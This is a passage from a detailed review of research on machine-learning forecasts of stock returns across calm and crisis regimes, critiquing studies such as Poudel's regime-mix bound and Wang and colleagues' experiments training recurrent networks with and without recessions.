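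The size of a forecast's error doesn't reliably show whether the relation between inputs and returns has changed. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, constructs examples in which one changes without the other. Suppose a forecaster always predicts zero in a market where returns are pure noise with a variance of 1. The noise variance then falls to 0.75, and returns start to depend on an input with a variance of 1, with a coefficient of 0.5. The forecaster's expected squared error is now 0.75 + 0.5² × 1, which is still 1, even though a quarter of the variance in returns has become predictable.

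In another of Rossi's examples, skill changes even though the relation between the input and the outcome stays constant. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, a model that knows the coefficient has a skill of 1.0% against a zero forecast when the input variance is 1, and 3.8% when it is 4. A network could therefore look more skilful in a turbulent period without any change in how the market works. This may partly explain why Aarab's regressions gained most over their benchmark in recessions.

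Real relations can also change. Rossi cites work by Ng and Wright, who found that the predictors that would have helped forecast the US economy in the 2007–09 crisis differed from those that help in normal times. Oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so. Traders can also remove a pattern by exploiting it. Sullivan, Timmermann and White found that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication.

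Rossi offers another explanation for such failures. A researcher who tries many predictors will find some that fit the past by accident. When one of them stops working, it looks as though the relation has broken down, when in fact there never was one. Selecting predictors this way is a form of overfitting, and in the record of a single model it can look exactly like a regime shift.

### When the mix of regimes changes

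A network can also do worse although neither regime has changed, simply because there are more crisis days than before. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, derives an exact expression for this effect. The market is always in one of two regimes, calm or crisis. Let R₀ be a model's expected error on calm days and R₁ its expected error on crisis days. If crisis days make up a share p of the training period and a share q of the future period, the expected errors are

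training: (1 − p)R₀ + pR₁

future: (1 − q)R₀ + qR₁

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (p − q)R₀ + (q − p)R₁, so

future error − training error = (q − p)(R₁ − R₀)

For example, suppose crisis days make up 10% of the training period and 40% of the future period, and a model gets the direction wrong on 46% of calm days and 52% of crisis days. Its expected error is 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.466 with the training mix and 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.484 with the future mix. The difference is 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018.

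The difference is zero if the shares are equal or if the model does equally well in both regimes. It is negative if crises become rarer, so a model trained mostly on a crisis may appear to improve when markets calm down.

An effect of 0.018 is hard to detect in practice because, over two years of trading (about 504 days), the standard error of an error rate from chance alone is about 0.022.

"Training error" in this identity means the expected error on new days with the same mix of regimes as the training data, so it leaves out overfitting. The identity also assumes that R₀ and R₁ stay the same. If the next crisis differed from the last and the crisis error rose from 0.52 to 0.55, that would add 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012, bringing the total increase to 0.030. Adjusting the regime shares cannot explain the extra 0.012, because it comes from a change within the crisis regime.

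If a network cannot observe the regime, a change in the mix of regimes may also look like a change in the relation between today's return and tomorrow's. Suppose that after a 3% fall, shares rise the next day 55% of the time in calm markets and 45% of the time in crises. If half the 3% falls in the training data came in calm markets, the network learns that a rise follows 50% of the time. If nine-tenths of later falls come in crises, the true figure drops to 46%, even though neither regime has changed.

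### A learner that has never seen a crisis

Poudel proves by a simple construction that no learning method can guarantee a low error for a network trained only on calm days (p = 0).

Imagine two possible worlds that are identical on calm days. In crises, a particular pattern of inputs appears that never occurs in calm markets. In world A the market always rises after this pattern, and in world B it always falls. Calm data look the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot know which one it is in. Whatever it predicts, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If 40% of future days are crisis days and the pattern appears on a fifth of those, the avoidable error in the worse world is at least

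0.40 × 0.20 × ½ = 0.04

A thousand more years of calm data would not reduce this figure. (Poudel writes the bound in terms of a measure of distance between regimes. By the paper's own definition of that distance, the stated bound is twice as large as the proof supports, but the argument itself holds.)

This is a worst case. If crisis markets follow the same relation as calm ones, a network trained on calm days may also do well in a crisis. The theorem proves only that calm data are not enough to determine whether they do. Once the training data include crisis days, the learner can begin to distinguish between these possibilities, and the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the effective sample size.

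### Long regimes and small samples

The effective sample size is the number of nearly independent observations that a series is worth. Regimes last for months or years, so if today is calm, tomorrow almost certainly will be too, and a second calm day adds little information about how often crises come. Poudel estimates the number by cutting the series into blocks long enough for the regime in one block to reveal almost nothing about the regime in the next:

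block length = ln(nC) ÷ g

effective sample size = n ÷ block length

Here n is the number of days, and g is the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis plus that of moving back. C is one divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. Long-lasting regimes make g small and the blocks long.

Suppose that calm periods last 200 trading days on average and crises last 50. The daily probabilities of leaving each regime are then 0.005 and 0.02, so g is 0.025, and crises take up a fifth of the time. The blocks must be 369 days long, so only five fit into eight years of trading (2,016 days). If both regimes were ten times shorter, 54 blocks would fit.

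Recessions are rarer still. The NBER lists 12 US recessions between the end of the wartime contraction in October 1945 and April 2020. The expansions between them lasted 64.2 months on average. The same formula gives eight blocks for those 74 and a half years of daily data.

The count is deliberately pessimistic, since thousands of days inside a long expansion still help a network learn how calm markets behave. But those days contain very little information about how one recession differs from another.

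Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reach a similar conclusion from another direction. They study models that learn from several sources of data, called domains, and must then perform on a new one. Their bound on the error in the new domain includes these two terms for sampling luck:

3√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

With n domains and m examples in each, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. More examples per domain shrink only the term that contains m.

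If each postwar recession counts as a domain, n is 12 and m, the average number of trading days in a recession, is about 216. At 90% confidence, the term with m is 0.08 and the other is 1.18. The error measure only ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the larger term to 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, would require 67 recessions, and at the postwar rate another 55 would take about 340 years. A model may still do much better than the bound guarantees. The bound also assumes that recessions are independent draws from one pool, which is questionable for episodes as different as a banking crisis and a pandemic.

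Both results treat time simply. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) describes a more general bound by Kuznetsov and Mohri for series whose behaviour drifts. It has one penalty for dependence between neighbouring observations and another for how much future data differ from the training data.

The analysis by Li and colleagues also makes overfitting harder to distinguish from regime shift. A network might forecast well on unseen days from the recessions in its training data but fail in the next recession because it learned features peculiar to the earlier ones. It would then have overfitted to the set of recessions without overfitting to the days within them. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs stronger regularisation for new domains than for familiar ones, and their image recognition experiments support this.

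### Poudel's test on ten share indices

Poudel tested the regime-mix effect on daily prices of ten share indices from 2000 to 2025, four from the United States and the rest from Europe and Asia. A statistical model with two hidden states classified each day as calm or crisis, based on its return and the volatility of the previous 20 days. Five forecasting models were then trained to predict the direction of the next day's move. Each was trained on eight years and tested on the next two. The window then moved forward two years, giving 84 windows in all.

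The five models were logistic regression, ridge classification, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small feed-forward neural network. None was recurrent; even the neural network read its inputs all at once and carried no hidden state from day to day. The identity holds for any forecaster, but the test doesn't measure how much worse an LSTM or a GRU does in crises.

For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the absolute difference between the future and training crisis shares by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. The rank correlation between this penalty and the size of the gap between future and training error was 0.729, with a 95% interval from 0.635 to 0.801. It was positive for all ten indices, from 0.372 for the Dow Jones to 0.949 for the EURO STOXX 50, though the interval included zero for two of them.

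Much of this correlation comes from the way Poudel defined the two quantities, though he takes it as confirmation that the mechanism is real. He measured both the calm error and the crisis error in the two-year test window, then calculated the "training error" by reweighting them with the training shares. By the identity, the gap must then equal the difference in shares times the difference in errors. The measure of how distinct the regimes are hardly varied (0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.02), so the penalty is almost exactly the difference in shares times a constant. The test therefore correlates two products that both contain the difference in shares.

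Karl Pearson warned in 1897 about correlations between quantities that share a component. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts how he showed that if three unrelated quantities x, y and z are equally variable, x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5. In *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) discuss a closer parallel from medicine, in which X and the change Y − X have a correlation of about −0.71 even though the scores X and Y are unrelated.

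The same arithmetic gives a benchmark for Poudel's figure, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If the difference in shares were unrelated to the difference in errors, and the logarithms of the two were normally distributed with equal variance, the rank correlation would be about 0.69, which is well inside Poudel's interval. The true benchmark could be higher or lower, depending on how much each quantity varied.

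Chong and colleagues dispute that a shared component makes a correlation false, and they have a point here too, because the gap did tend to be larger in windows where the crisis share had changed more. But forecasts made by coin toss would also tend to give a positive correlation, because the formula would multiply any chance difference between the two error rates by the change in shares. In a window with 100 crisis days and 400 calm days, that chance difference has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

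The calm and crisis errors both come from the test window, so by design neither overfitting nor a change within a regime can affect the gap. The correlation therefore cannot show how much of a model's real deterioration came from the mix of regimes. The interval is also probably too narrow, because Poudel treats the 84 windows as independent even though the ten indices went through the crises of 2008 and 2020 together.

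A forecaster does not know the future crisis share, so Poudel repeated the calculation using only the training data. The correlation fell to 0.084, with an interval from −0.097 to 0.272. He concludes that regimes are easy to recognise afterwards but their arrival cannot be forecast from windows of this length.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Instead of the future crisis share, Poudel used the estimated probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. In the example with calm periods of 200 days and crises of 50, the one-day probability is 0.5%, while the expected crisis share over the next two years, starting from a calm day, is about 18%. With a number as small as 0.5% in the formula, the penalty is nearly the same as the past crisis share, and there is no reason for that share to track the gap.

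A better substitute would be the expected share over two years, but in a model with fixed probabilities that is always close to the long-run share, so it would rarely predict much change. Forecasting the share would require other information, such as economic indicators, which Poudel did not try. The 0.084 is therefore not evidence that crises are hard to forecast, though they may well be as hard to forecast as he says.

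### One recession to learn from and one to test on

The causes are hardest to separate when a network has trained through only one recession and is tested on only one other. For example, a hypothetical network that trained through the 2007–09 recession might get the direction wrong on 46% of days in that recession and 56% of days in the 2020 one.

That recession had only 43 trading days, so the second figure has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The ten-point rise could therefore be due to chance. Noisier markets could also explain a little of it, because doubling the noise around a signal with a 46% error rate raises that rate to about 48%.

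A researcher could check for ordinary overfitting by holding out some days from 2008 and testing the network on them. If it fails there too, it only memorised its training examples. If it does well, it learned a pattern that held through that recession, but its failure in 2020 still has two possible explanations. The pattern may have been peculiar to 2008, a recession that began in housing and banking, in which case the network overfitted to the one recession in its training data. Or the pattern may be common in recessions, and the pandemic changed it for a time. The network could be useful again in the next recession only if the second explanation is right, and two recessions are too few to tell.

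## Training with and without a recession

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a recession in the training data helps. They trained recurrent networks on S&P 500 data that either did or did not include a recession, then measured the networks' errors in the next recession. They found no consistent benefit, but the experiment is too small and too flawed to rule one out.

Wang and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 6 April 2023. Quantpedia's *Impact of Business Cycles on Machine Learning Predictions* quotes at length from a later version, dated 29 October 2023 and submitted to the journal *Decision Support Systems*. FSA ULaval's faculty page for co-author *Hsuan Fu* lists articles up to 2025 but no journal version of this paper. No independent replication seems to exist. The figures below come from the first version unless stated otherwise.

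### Seven pairs of recessions

The data run from 1 December 1969 to 13 May 2020 and contain eight recessions. Wang and colleagues divided the data into seven overlapping sub-periods, each running from one recession to the next. The earlier recession was available for training, and the later one was used for testing. For example, the 1973–75 recession is the test recession in one sub-period and the training recession in the next.

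Each sub-period has two alternative training sets of equal size. The with-recession set contains days from the earlier recession and from an expansion, and at most half are recession days. The expansion-only set comes from the expansion between the two recessions, with a gap on either side. The validation data include the first 30% of the later recession. The out-of-sample data contain the other 70% and an equal number of expansion days, which appear to come straight after the recession.

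On each training set, Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a GRU to forecast the next day's index level. They used the validation data to choose among three layer widths and three window lengths (five, seven or nine days). This produced 42 networks, in 21 pairs that differ only in their training set. Before calculating squared errors, they standardised prices using the mean and standard deviation of the true prices, so the errors have no units.

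### Larger errors in recessions

Of the 21 networks trained without a recession, 15 had a larger squared error in the recession half of the test than in the expansion half. The other six were all the networks tested on the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82, the two with ordinary volatility. Wang and colleagues suggest that effective monetary policy had stabilised the market. They don't test that explanation, and the low volatility is enough to explain the errors, whatever its cause.

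Because squared error rises with volatility, the count of 15 is little evidence about skill. Out-of-sample R² was lower in the recession for 13 of the 21 networks. A count at least that high would occur about 19% of the time if each network independently had a 50% chance of a lower R². Across the experiment, volatility had a correlation of 0.74 with squared error but only 0.21 with R², so the networks tended to do slightly better relative to the benchmark when markets were volatile.

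After training with a recession, the GRU did worse in the 2020 recession than in the 1973–75 recession by squared error, but better by R². Its squared error was 0.028 in 1973–75 and 0.452 in 2020, 16 times as large. Its R² was −0.99 in 1973–75 and −0.17 in 2020. It came much closer to the benchmark in 2020 because the benchmark's errors were also very large.

### Eleven improvements out of 21

With a recession in the training data, 11 of the 21 networks had a lower error in the test recession, and 16 had a lower error on the expansion days. The table shows the change in recession error for each pair, calculated from the published errors. A negative figure means that the error was lower with a recession in the training data.

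| Training recession | Test recession | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 1973–75 | −65% | −13% | −1% |
| 1973–75 | 1980 | +32% | +40% | +3% |
| 1980 | 1981–82 | +46% | +56% | −4% |
| 1981–82 | 1990–91 | −28% | −40% | +12% |
| 1990–91 | 2001 | −43% | −38% | +2% |
| 2001 | 2007–09 | +10% | +15% | −0.3% |
| 2007–09 | 2020 | −22% | +12% | −26% |

The chance of getting at least 11 heads from 21 coin tosses is exactly one half. (In their introduction, Wang and colleagues put the figure at 22 of 42, but 42 networks make only 21 pairs.)

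The 21 pairs are also not independent trials. The three networks in a sub-period are trained on the same days and given the same test, so their results tend to move together. The LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM changed in the same direction in six of the seven sub-periods. In each sub-period, either all three networks had larger errors in recessions or none did. The 15 of 21 pairs with larger errors are therefore equivalent to 5 of 7 sub-periods, and seven fair coin tosses give at least five heads 23% of the time.

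The same caution applies to the better forecasts in expansions. If the pairs were independent, 16 or more improvements out of 21 would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. If the networks' results within each sub-period were strongly correlated, the evidence would be closer to 5 improvements out of 7, which could easily occur by chance.

The size of the changes is more informative than the count. With recession data, the error is about 8% lower on average (95% interval: 28% lower to 18% higher). This estimate averages the three networks in each sub-period on a logarithmic scale and treats the seven sub-periods as independent. The interval is compatible with a sizeable benefit, no effect or some harm.

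Most of the large changes in error were in the two kinds of LSTM. The GRU's error changed little with the training data, by between −4% and +12% outside the 2020 test. When trained without a recession, the GRU had the lowest recession error in five of the seven sub-periods.

### Whether the cause of the recession matters

Wang and colleagues suggest that recession data often fail to help because recessions have different causes, so prices in one are a poor guide to prices in another. Their example is the pair of recessions that showed no improvements, in which the networks were trained on the recession that followed the 1973 oil embargo and tested on the 1980 recession, which the authors attribute to strict monetary policy.

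Other pairs don't fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues link both the 1980 and the 1981–82 recessions to monetary policy aimed at high inflation, so training on the first should have helped the networks predict the second. But it raised the LSTM's error by 46% and the bidirectional LSTM's by 56%. Training on the 2007–09 banking crisis seemed to help two of the three networks in the pandemic recession, which had a different cause. Seven noisy comparisons can't refute the idea that causes matter, but these don't support it.

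### Interest rates, momentum and economic data

Wang and colleagues then added the risk-free rate as an input, using the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. This rate closely follows Federal Reserve policy, so they expected it to help most in recessions caused by tight money. Adding it lowered the recession error of 9 of the 21 networks trained without a recession and 8 of the 21 trained with one. For the 1980 and 1981–82 recessions, where they had most reason to expect a benefit, it lowered the error in 5 of 12 cases.

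In the first version, the table shows 17 improvements out of 42, but the introduction gives 25 and describes the rate as possibly beneficial. The authors may have counted the networks that did not improve, since 42 − 17 = 25. The October version corrects the figure to 17, which Quantpedia quotes, but the authors still write that the input may have a positive effect.

The same retraining is a rough check on the recession result. With the risk-free rate as an input, training on recession data lowered the recession error in 10 of 21 pairs, bringing the total to 21 of 42. The effect had the same direction as before in 16 of the 21 pairs. The choice of training set therefore seems to have a fairly repeatable effect within a sub-period, although recession data helps in some sub-periods and hurts in others. But in the 2020 test, the direction reversed for all three networks.

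When the risk-free rate was added as an input to the models trained without a recession, the bidirectional LSTM's error in 2020 rose from 0.48 to 1.52, while the LSTM's error fell from 1.65 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues describe no repeated runs from different starting weights, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from the new input and how much from variation between training runs.

The October version also tests velocity (the change in price) and momentum (the change in velocity) as inputs. These improved 24 of 42 networks. Economic variables improved 7 of 9 networks trained only on expansions and 4 of 9 trained on both expansions and recessions. Nine fair coin flips give at least seven heads 9% of the time, so seven of nine isn't surprising in a study that tried several sets of inputs. In a related undergraduate thesis, Wang and colleagues added the VIX and again found no significant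 improvement in recessions.

### No network beat the benchmark

All 42 networks in the main comparison had a negative R² in the test recession. The median was −1.55, so a typical network's squared error was about two and a half times that of the historical average. The best R² was −0.17 and the worst was −16.04. Adding the risk-free rate did not raise any network's R² above zero.

With forecasts this poor, a lower error may only mean that the network's forecasts stayed closer to the latest price. In the experiment's largest improvement, for example, the LSTM tested on 1973–75 had a 65% lower error when its training data included a recession, but its R² only rose from −16.0 to −5.3. Its squared error fell from 17 times the benchmark's to about six times, so an investor would still have done better to ignore both versions.

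A network with a very poor R² may still distinguish better days from worse ones, for example if its forecasts are always 2 percentage points too high. The correlation between predicted and actual returns would be a simple check for this, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

They take the agreement between squared error and R² as a sign that their results are robust. When training sets are compared, though, the network with the lower squared error almost always has the higher R², because both networks in a pair are tested on the same days against the same benchmark. The only exception among the 21 pairs is the LSTM tested on 2020, possibly because squared error uses price levels while R² uses logarithms.

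### A gain calculated from predicted returns

Their third measure, the gain in certainty-equivalent return, has a more basic problem. Normally a researcher would calculate it from the returns that an investor earned by following the forecasts. Wang and colleagues instead used the returns that the network predicted:

gain = [mean(r̂ₜ) − (3/2) × variance(r̂ₜ)] − [mean(rₜ) − (3/2) × variance(rₜ)]

Here r̂ₜ is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted price to the previous day's true price. The first bracket covers the test period, and the second uses actual returns from before the test. A network can therefore score well by predicting large rises, whether or not they happen.

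Of the 21 networks trained without a recession, 16 had a higher gain in recessions than in expansions, possibly because their forecasts reacted slowly to falling markets. For example, if the index falls from 4,000 to 3,900 and then to 3,800, a network that reacts slowly might forecast 3,950 for the next day. Its predicted return is then +3.9%, which raises the gain even if the market falls again.

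The LSTM trained without a recession and tested on 2020 had the highest gain in the main comparison, 0.068. To reach that figure, it must have predicted an average rise of nearly 7% a day or more during the pandemic crash. It also had the largest squared error of the 42 networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models become more valuable in volatile periods, but the gain measure cannot support that conclusion.

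### Other differences between the training sets

The two training sets should differ only in whether they contain a recession, but they also differ in age. The expansion-only set lies between the two recessions, while the with-recession set reaches back into the earlier one. In the last sub-period, the with-recession set includes data from 2007–09, but the expansion-only set must begin after June 2009. If newer data are more useful for forecasting, the age difference puts the with-recession networks at a disadvantage and could hide a benefit of training on a recession.

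Keeping the sets equal in size makes the comparison fairer, but it means that recession days replace expansion days. Someone building a network for practical use could add the recession days and keep all the expansion days.

Expansion forecasts may have improved because the with-recession training data and the test data both include a recovery. In the first sub-period, the with-recession data begin at the start of a recession, so their expansion days must come from the recovery that follows. If the later sub-periods follow the same pattern, the with-recession networks were trained on a recovery and tested on expansion days that also came from one. The expansion-only set begins after a gap, so it misses the earliest part of the recovery.

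Prices rose substantially between some training and test periods. The S&P 500 closed at 677 points in March 2009 and at 3,386 in February 2020. Hewamalage and colleagues showed that such a rise handicaps networks trained on raw prices, and the older training set probably has the lower prices. However, five of the six networks tested on 2020 had a positive certainty-equivalent gain, so their average forecast was above the previous close rather than confined to the lower prices of their training years.

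The validation data included the first 30% of the recession used for testing, so even the "expansion-only" networks had settings chosen partly on recession data. The two groups are therefore more alike than their names suggest. A forecaster also couldn't have made this split at the time, since nobody knows when 30% of a recession has passed until it has ended.

The 2020 test depends heavily on how the recession is dated. If Wang and colleagues dated it from 1 February to 1 April, 70% of it is 29 trading days, and the data end on 13 May, exactly 29 trading days after 1 April. The validation data would then have stopped on 20 February, one day after the market's peak, and contained almost none of the crash. Most of April would have counted as expansion, although NBER places it in the recession.

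Some training sets were also very small. The expansion between the 1980 and 1981–82 recessions lasted twelve months, so each training set in that sub-period had fewer than about 250 days. Even the smallest LSTM had about 13,200 weights to fit.

### Other studies with crisis data

Nematirad, Ahmadisharaf and Lashgari (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Forecasting the Performance of US Stock Market Indices During COVID-19*. They trained an LSTM on three samples of S&P 500 data from June 2009 onwards. The first sample ended before the pandemic, and the other two included progressively more of it. The LSTM's R² rose from 0.94 to 0.96 and then to 0.98, which they attribute to the pandemic data.

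This R² measures the fit to price levels, and they report no persistence benchmark. The three results also seem to come from different test periods. Dividing a mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the test prices, which would be the same for all three results if the test days were the same. Their figures give variances of about 970, 1,390 and 2,680, and rounding can't explain differences that large. The errors look more like root mean squared errors, but the variances would still differ if they were. The reported error fell by only 8%, so most of the rise in R² came from the wider spread of prices in the later tests.

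Herrig (2025), in *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks*, used LSTMs to forecast value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, fixed share of days. On three share indices, the networks did poorly in the calm years 2017 and 2018 but did better overall than standard models in the turbulent years 2021 and 2022. The networks tested on the later years had about 1,000 more days of training data, including the 2020 crash. It is similarly unclear here whether training on the crash helped, because the extra data may also have helped. Herrig emphasises the networks' need for large training sets and found that their performance depended on how training was initialised.

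*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024) found little benefit from training on earlier crises when forecasting China's economic output. It reports that accuracy did not fall much between the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and the larger swings of 2008–10. But accuracy was lower during the pandemic, particularly at turning points, even though the training data included the earlier crises. The swings of 2020–22 were also much larger than those in either earlier crisis, so the models again had to forecast conditions unlike those in their training data.

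The study that comes closest to varying only the amount of crisis data uses a language model. In *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning*, Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a fixed number of past examples and asked it to forecast the next day's squared return. When recent volatility was high, they drew a larger share of the examples from turbulent days, which helped most in turbulent periods. Their S&P 500 forecasts had an error about 27% lower than the best classical model's, but that difference reflects the whole system, not just the crisis examples.

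Examples with large moves may also help just by raising the volatility forecast, which makes it more accurate on turbulent days and less accurate on calm ones. Asaad and colleagues do find a trade-off between adapting to the regime and keeping the average error low. Neither result shows that crisis examples would help a network forecast the direction of prices.

### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would start from one training set and remove a recession from it. Suppose the training data run from 1992 to 2006, a period that includes only the 2001 recession, and the test is the 2007–09 recession. A researcher could train one model without the roughly 165 trading days of the 2001 recession and another without the same number of expansion days. The two training sets would have the same length and cover the same years, differing only in which days are missing.

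Repeating this with 20 separate 165-day stretches of expansion would show how much the error changes simply because 165 days are missing. If the recession days were no more useful than others, there would be only about a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance that deleting them would raise the error more than deleting any of the 20 alternatives. Some of the alternatives should be turbulent periods, such as the autumn of 1998 or the summer of 2002. If deleting those raises the error just as much, the network needs examples of volatile markets, and whether the economy was in recession matters little.

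Several other changes would remove the flaws described above:

- The network should forecast returns instead of price levels, and the researcher should report skill against a zero forecast separately for recession and expansion days.
- The validation data should end before the test recession begins.
- Each network should run about 30 times from different starting weights, as in Sitaula and Opitz's benchmark.
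- Any measure of investment value should use the returns that a simulated portfolio actually earned.

Pooling several hundred stocks, as Fischer and Krauss did, would help with the shortage of training days, but not with the shortage of recessions.

Repeated runs don't solve that shortage either. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) scores return forecasts by named crisis, using five test folds and three random starts. At the shortest horizon, forecasting with a mixture of bell curves instead of one improved the score by 4.4% in the turbulent 1970s but worsened it by 5.3% in the 2008 crisis. Testing on only one of those crises would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

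Knowing which past days a forecast relies on would also help. *LGB+* (2026) describes a way to write an economic forecast as a weighted average of past outcomes, which works for methods such as least squares and gradient boosting. In one example, the four quarters from spring 2008 to early 2009 had the largest weight of any year, at 0.35. Running one of these methods alongside the network would show whether the recession days had much influence on a comparable forecast.

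Even a clean design would need many more recessions. With seven test recessions counted once each, only a unanimous result would be significant at the 5% level, because at least six of the seven would agree in either direction by chance 12.5% of the time. If the effects varied as much as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, reliably detecting a 10% reduction in error would take about 50 recessions. Better measurements would reduce that number, and other countries could supply more cases, although their recessions often coincide.

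The researcher should first check that the experiment can detect a benefit from training with a recession. One way is to add an artificial pattern, such as a slight tendency for falls to continue, to the recession days in both the training and test data, and vary its strength. This would show how strong a pattern must be before the networks trained with the recession do better. A null result on the real data would then rule out patterns stronger than that, but not weaker ones.

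## Studies that find recurrent networks profitable, and when

Some researchers report large profits from recurrent networks, and in one study the gains were largest in recessions. These networks forecast monthly returns, ranked hundreds of stocks against one another, or set positions in dozens of markets at once, whereas Wang and colleagues, and Sitaula and Opitz, tested next-day index forecasts.

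### Three profitable designs

Babiak and Baruník (2020), in *Deep Learning, Predictability, and Optimal Portfolio Returns*, forecast the monthly return of the S&P 500 minus that of Treasury bills. Their LSTM takes twelve predictors from Goyal and Welch's data set, including the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate and the term spread (long-term minus short-term interest rates). Every quarter, they try 100 random combinations of settings, retrain on the previous ten years and average the forecasts of five networks with different starting weights. A network of this shape has about 3,000 weights, but ten years contain only 120 monthly returns.

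They then simulated an investor with a risk aversion of 4 who divides money between the index and Treasury bills each quarter. The investor can borrow to hold shares worth up to twice their wealth, or sell short shares worth up to all of it. From February 1955 to December 2018, the LSTM's forecasts gave this investor a certainty-equivalent return of 10.0% a year, compared with 4.7% for a forecast of the average return. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.049 to 0.175. Feedforward networks, which carry no hidden state from one month to the next, gave certainty-equivalent returns between 5.5% and 7.3%, and linear regressions gave at most 2.8%.

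The benchmark portfolio was weak. The monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares since 1871 is 0.108, so an investor who kept a constant fraction of their wealth in the index would probably have beaten the benchmark too. Babiak and Baruník do not report such a portfolio, but the LSTM's Sharpe ratio is also well above 0.108.

Fischer and Krauss used each of their methods to pick ten S&P 500 stocks to buy and ten to sell short every day from December 1992 to October 2015. Their LSTM earned an average of 0.46% a day before trading costs and 0.26% after. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 5.8 before costs and 2.3 after, compared with 0.35 for the market. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, earned 0.43% a day before costs, a feedforward network 0.32% and a logistic regression 0.26%. The LSTM's picks were significantly more accurate than those of the other methods.

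Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, which covers 65 futures and currency series, from share indices and government bonds to crude oil and oats. (A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase at a later date.) They trained 16 kinds of model to choose a daily position in each market, from fully short to fully long, by maximising the Sharpe ratio directly instead of minimising forecast error. They first trained the models on data from 1990 to 2010, then tested them on 2010 to 2024, retraining every five years. For each design, they ran 50 networks and averaged the positions of the ten that did best on validation data.

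The table shows annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs for six of the models.

| Model | 2010–24 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–24 | 2020 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with input selection | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| LSTM followed by a transformer | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.17 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.27 | 2.66 | 2.08 | 2.08 | −0.14 |
| xLSTM | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
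| Plain LSTM | 1.48 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.07 | −1.51 |
| Simple linear model | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 3.02 |

With input selection, an extra network weights each input every day before it enters the LSTM. A transformer compares all the days in a window with one another, without a hidden state. The Temporal Fusion Transformer combines this with an LSTM and input selection. The xLSTM is a later version of the LSTM with a larger memory and exponential gates.

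The six best models all contain a recurrent layer of the LSTM family. Two transformers without one had ratios of 0.75 and 0.38, compared with 0.77 for the linear model. This is good evidence that recurrence helped on these data. The order among the best models is less certain, because it changed when Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues required every network to have between one and two million weights. The LSTM followed by a transformer dropped from 2.29 to 0.56, while the LSTM with input selection, which already met the requirement, stayed at 2.40.

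### Results in recessions

Babiak and Baruník split their results by NBER's recession dates. The figures are certainty-equivalent returns in percent a year.

| Forecast | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| LSTM | 8.0 | 26.8 |
| Feedforward, one layer | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Feedforward, two layers | 5.3 | 20.8 |
| Feedforward, three layers | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The LSTM beat the average-return forecast by 3 points in expansions and by more than 23 points in recessions. Recessions made up about an eighth of the months but accounted for roughly half of the total gain.

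Those months come from nine recessions and contain about 34 quarterly decisions, so a few good decisions could account for much of the result. Adding a third layer to the feedforward network cut its return in recessions from 20.8% to 6.9%, which suggests that the recession figures are imprecise. The LSTM's advantage also depends on how often the investor trades. When the portfolio was changed yearly instead of quarterly, the LSTM's gain in recessions was only 1.1 points and no longer significant.

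Babiak and Baruník also tried a simpler strategy in which each month's position is proportional to the forecast. In recessions, the LSTM's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.197, about the same as the 0.199 from a linear regression on all twelve predictors. Over the whole period, the LSTM's ratio was 0.113, compared with 0.053 for the regression. Much of the recession profit may therefore come from the predictors themselves, with the network adding more in normal times.

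Fischer and Krauss's LSTM was unremarkable in the 2008–09 crisis, while their random forest did much better, with an annual Sharpe ratio of up to 6 after costs. From 2001 to 2009, investing a constant dollar a day would have made about $5.60 with the random forest and $4 with the LSTM. Most of the random forest's profit came from the crisis, which Fischer and Krauss attribute to its robustness to outliers.

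Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' test period contains one US recession, in early 2020. That year the plain LSTM lost money and two of the three best models roughly broke even, while the xLSTM and the linear model had their best years. These figures are hard to reconcile with Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' description of the leading models as robust in volatile periods such as 2020 to 2022. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the plain LSTM and the xLSTM. But this is one year, and NBER counts only about two months of it as recession. The first training period contained three recessions, so a lack of recession data does not obviously explain the plain LSTM's loss.

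### Why returns might be easier to forecast in recessions

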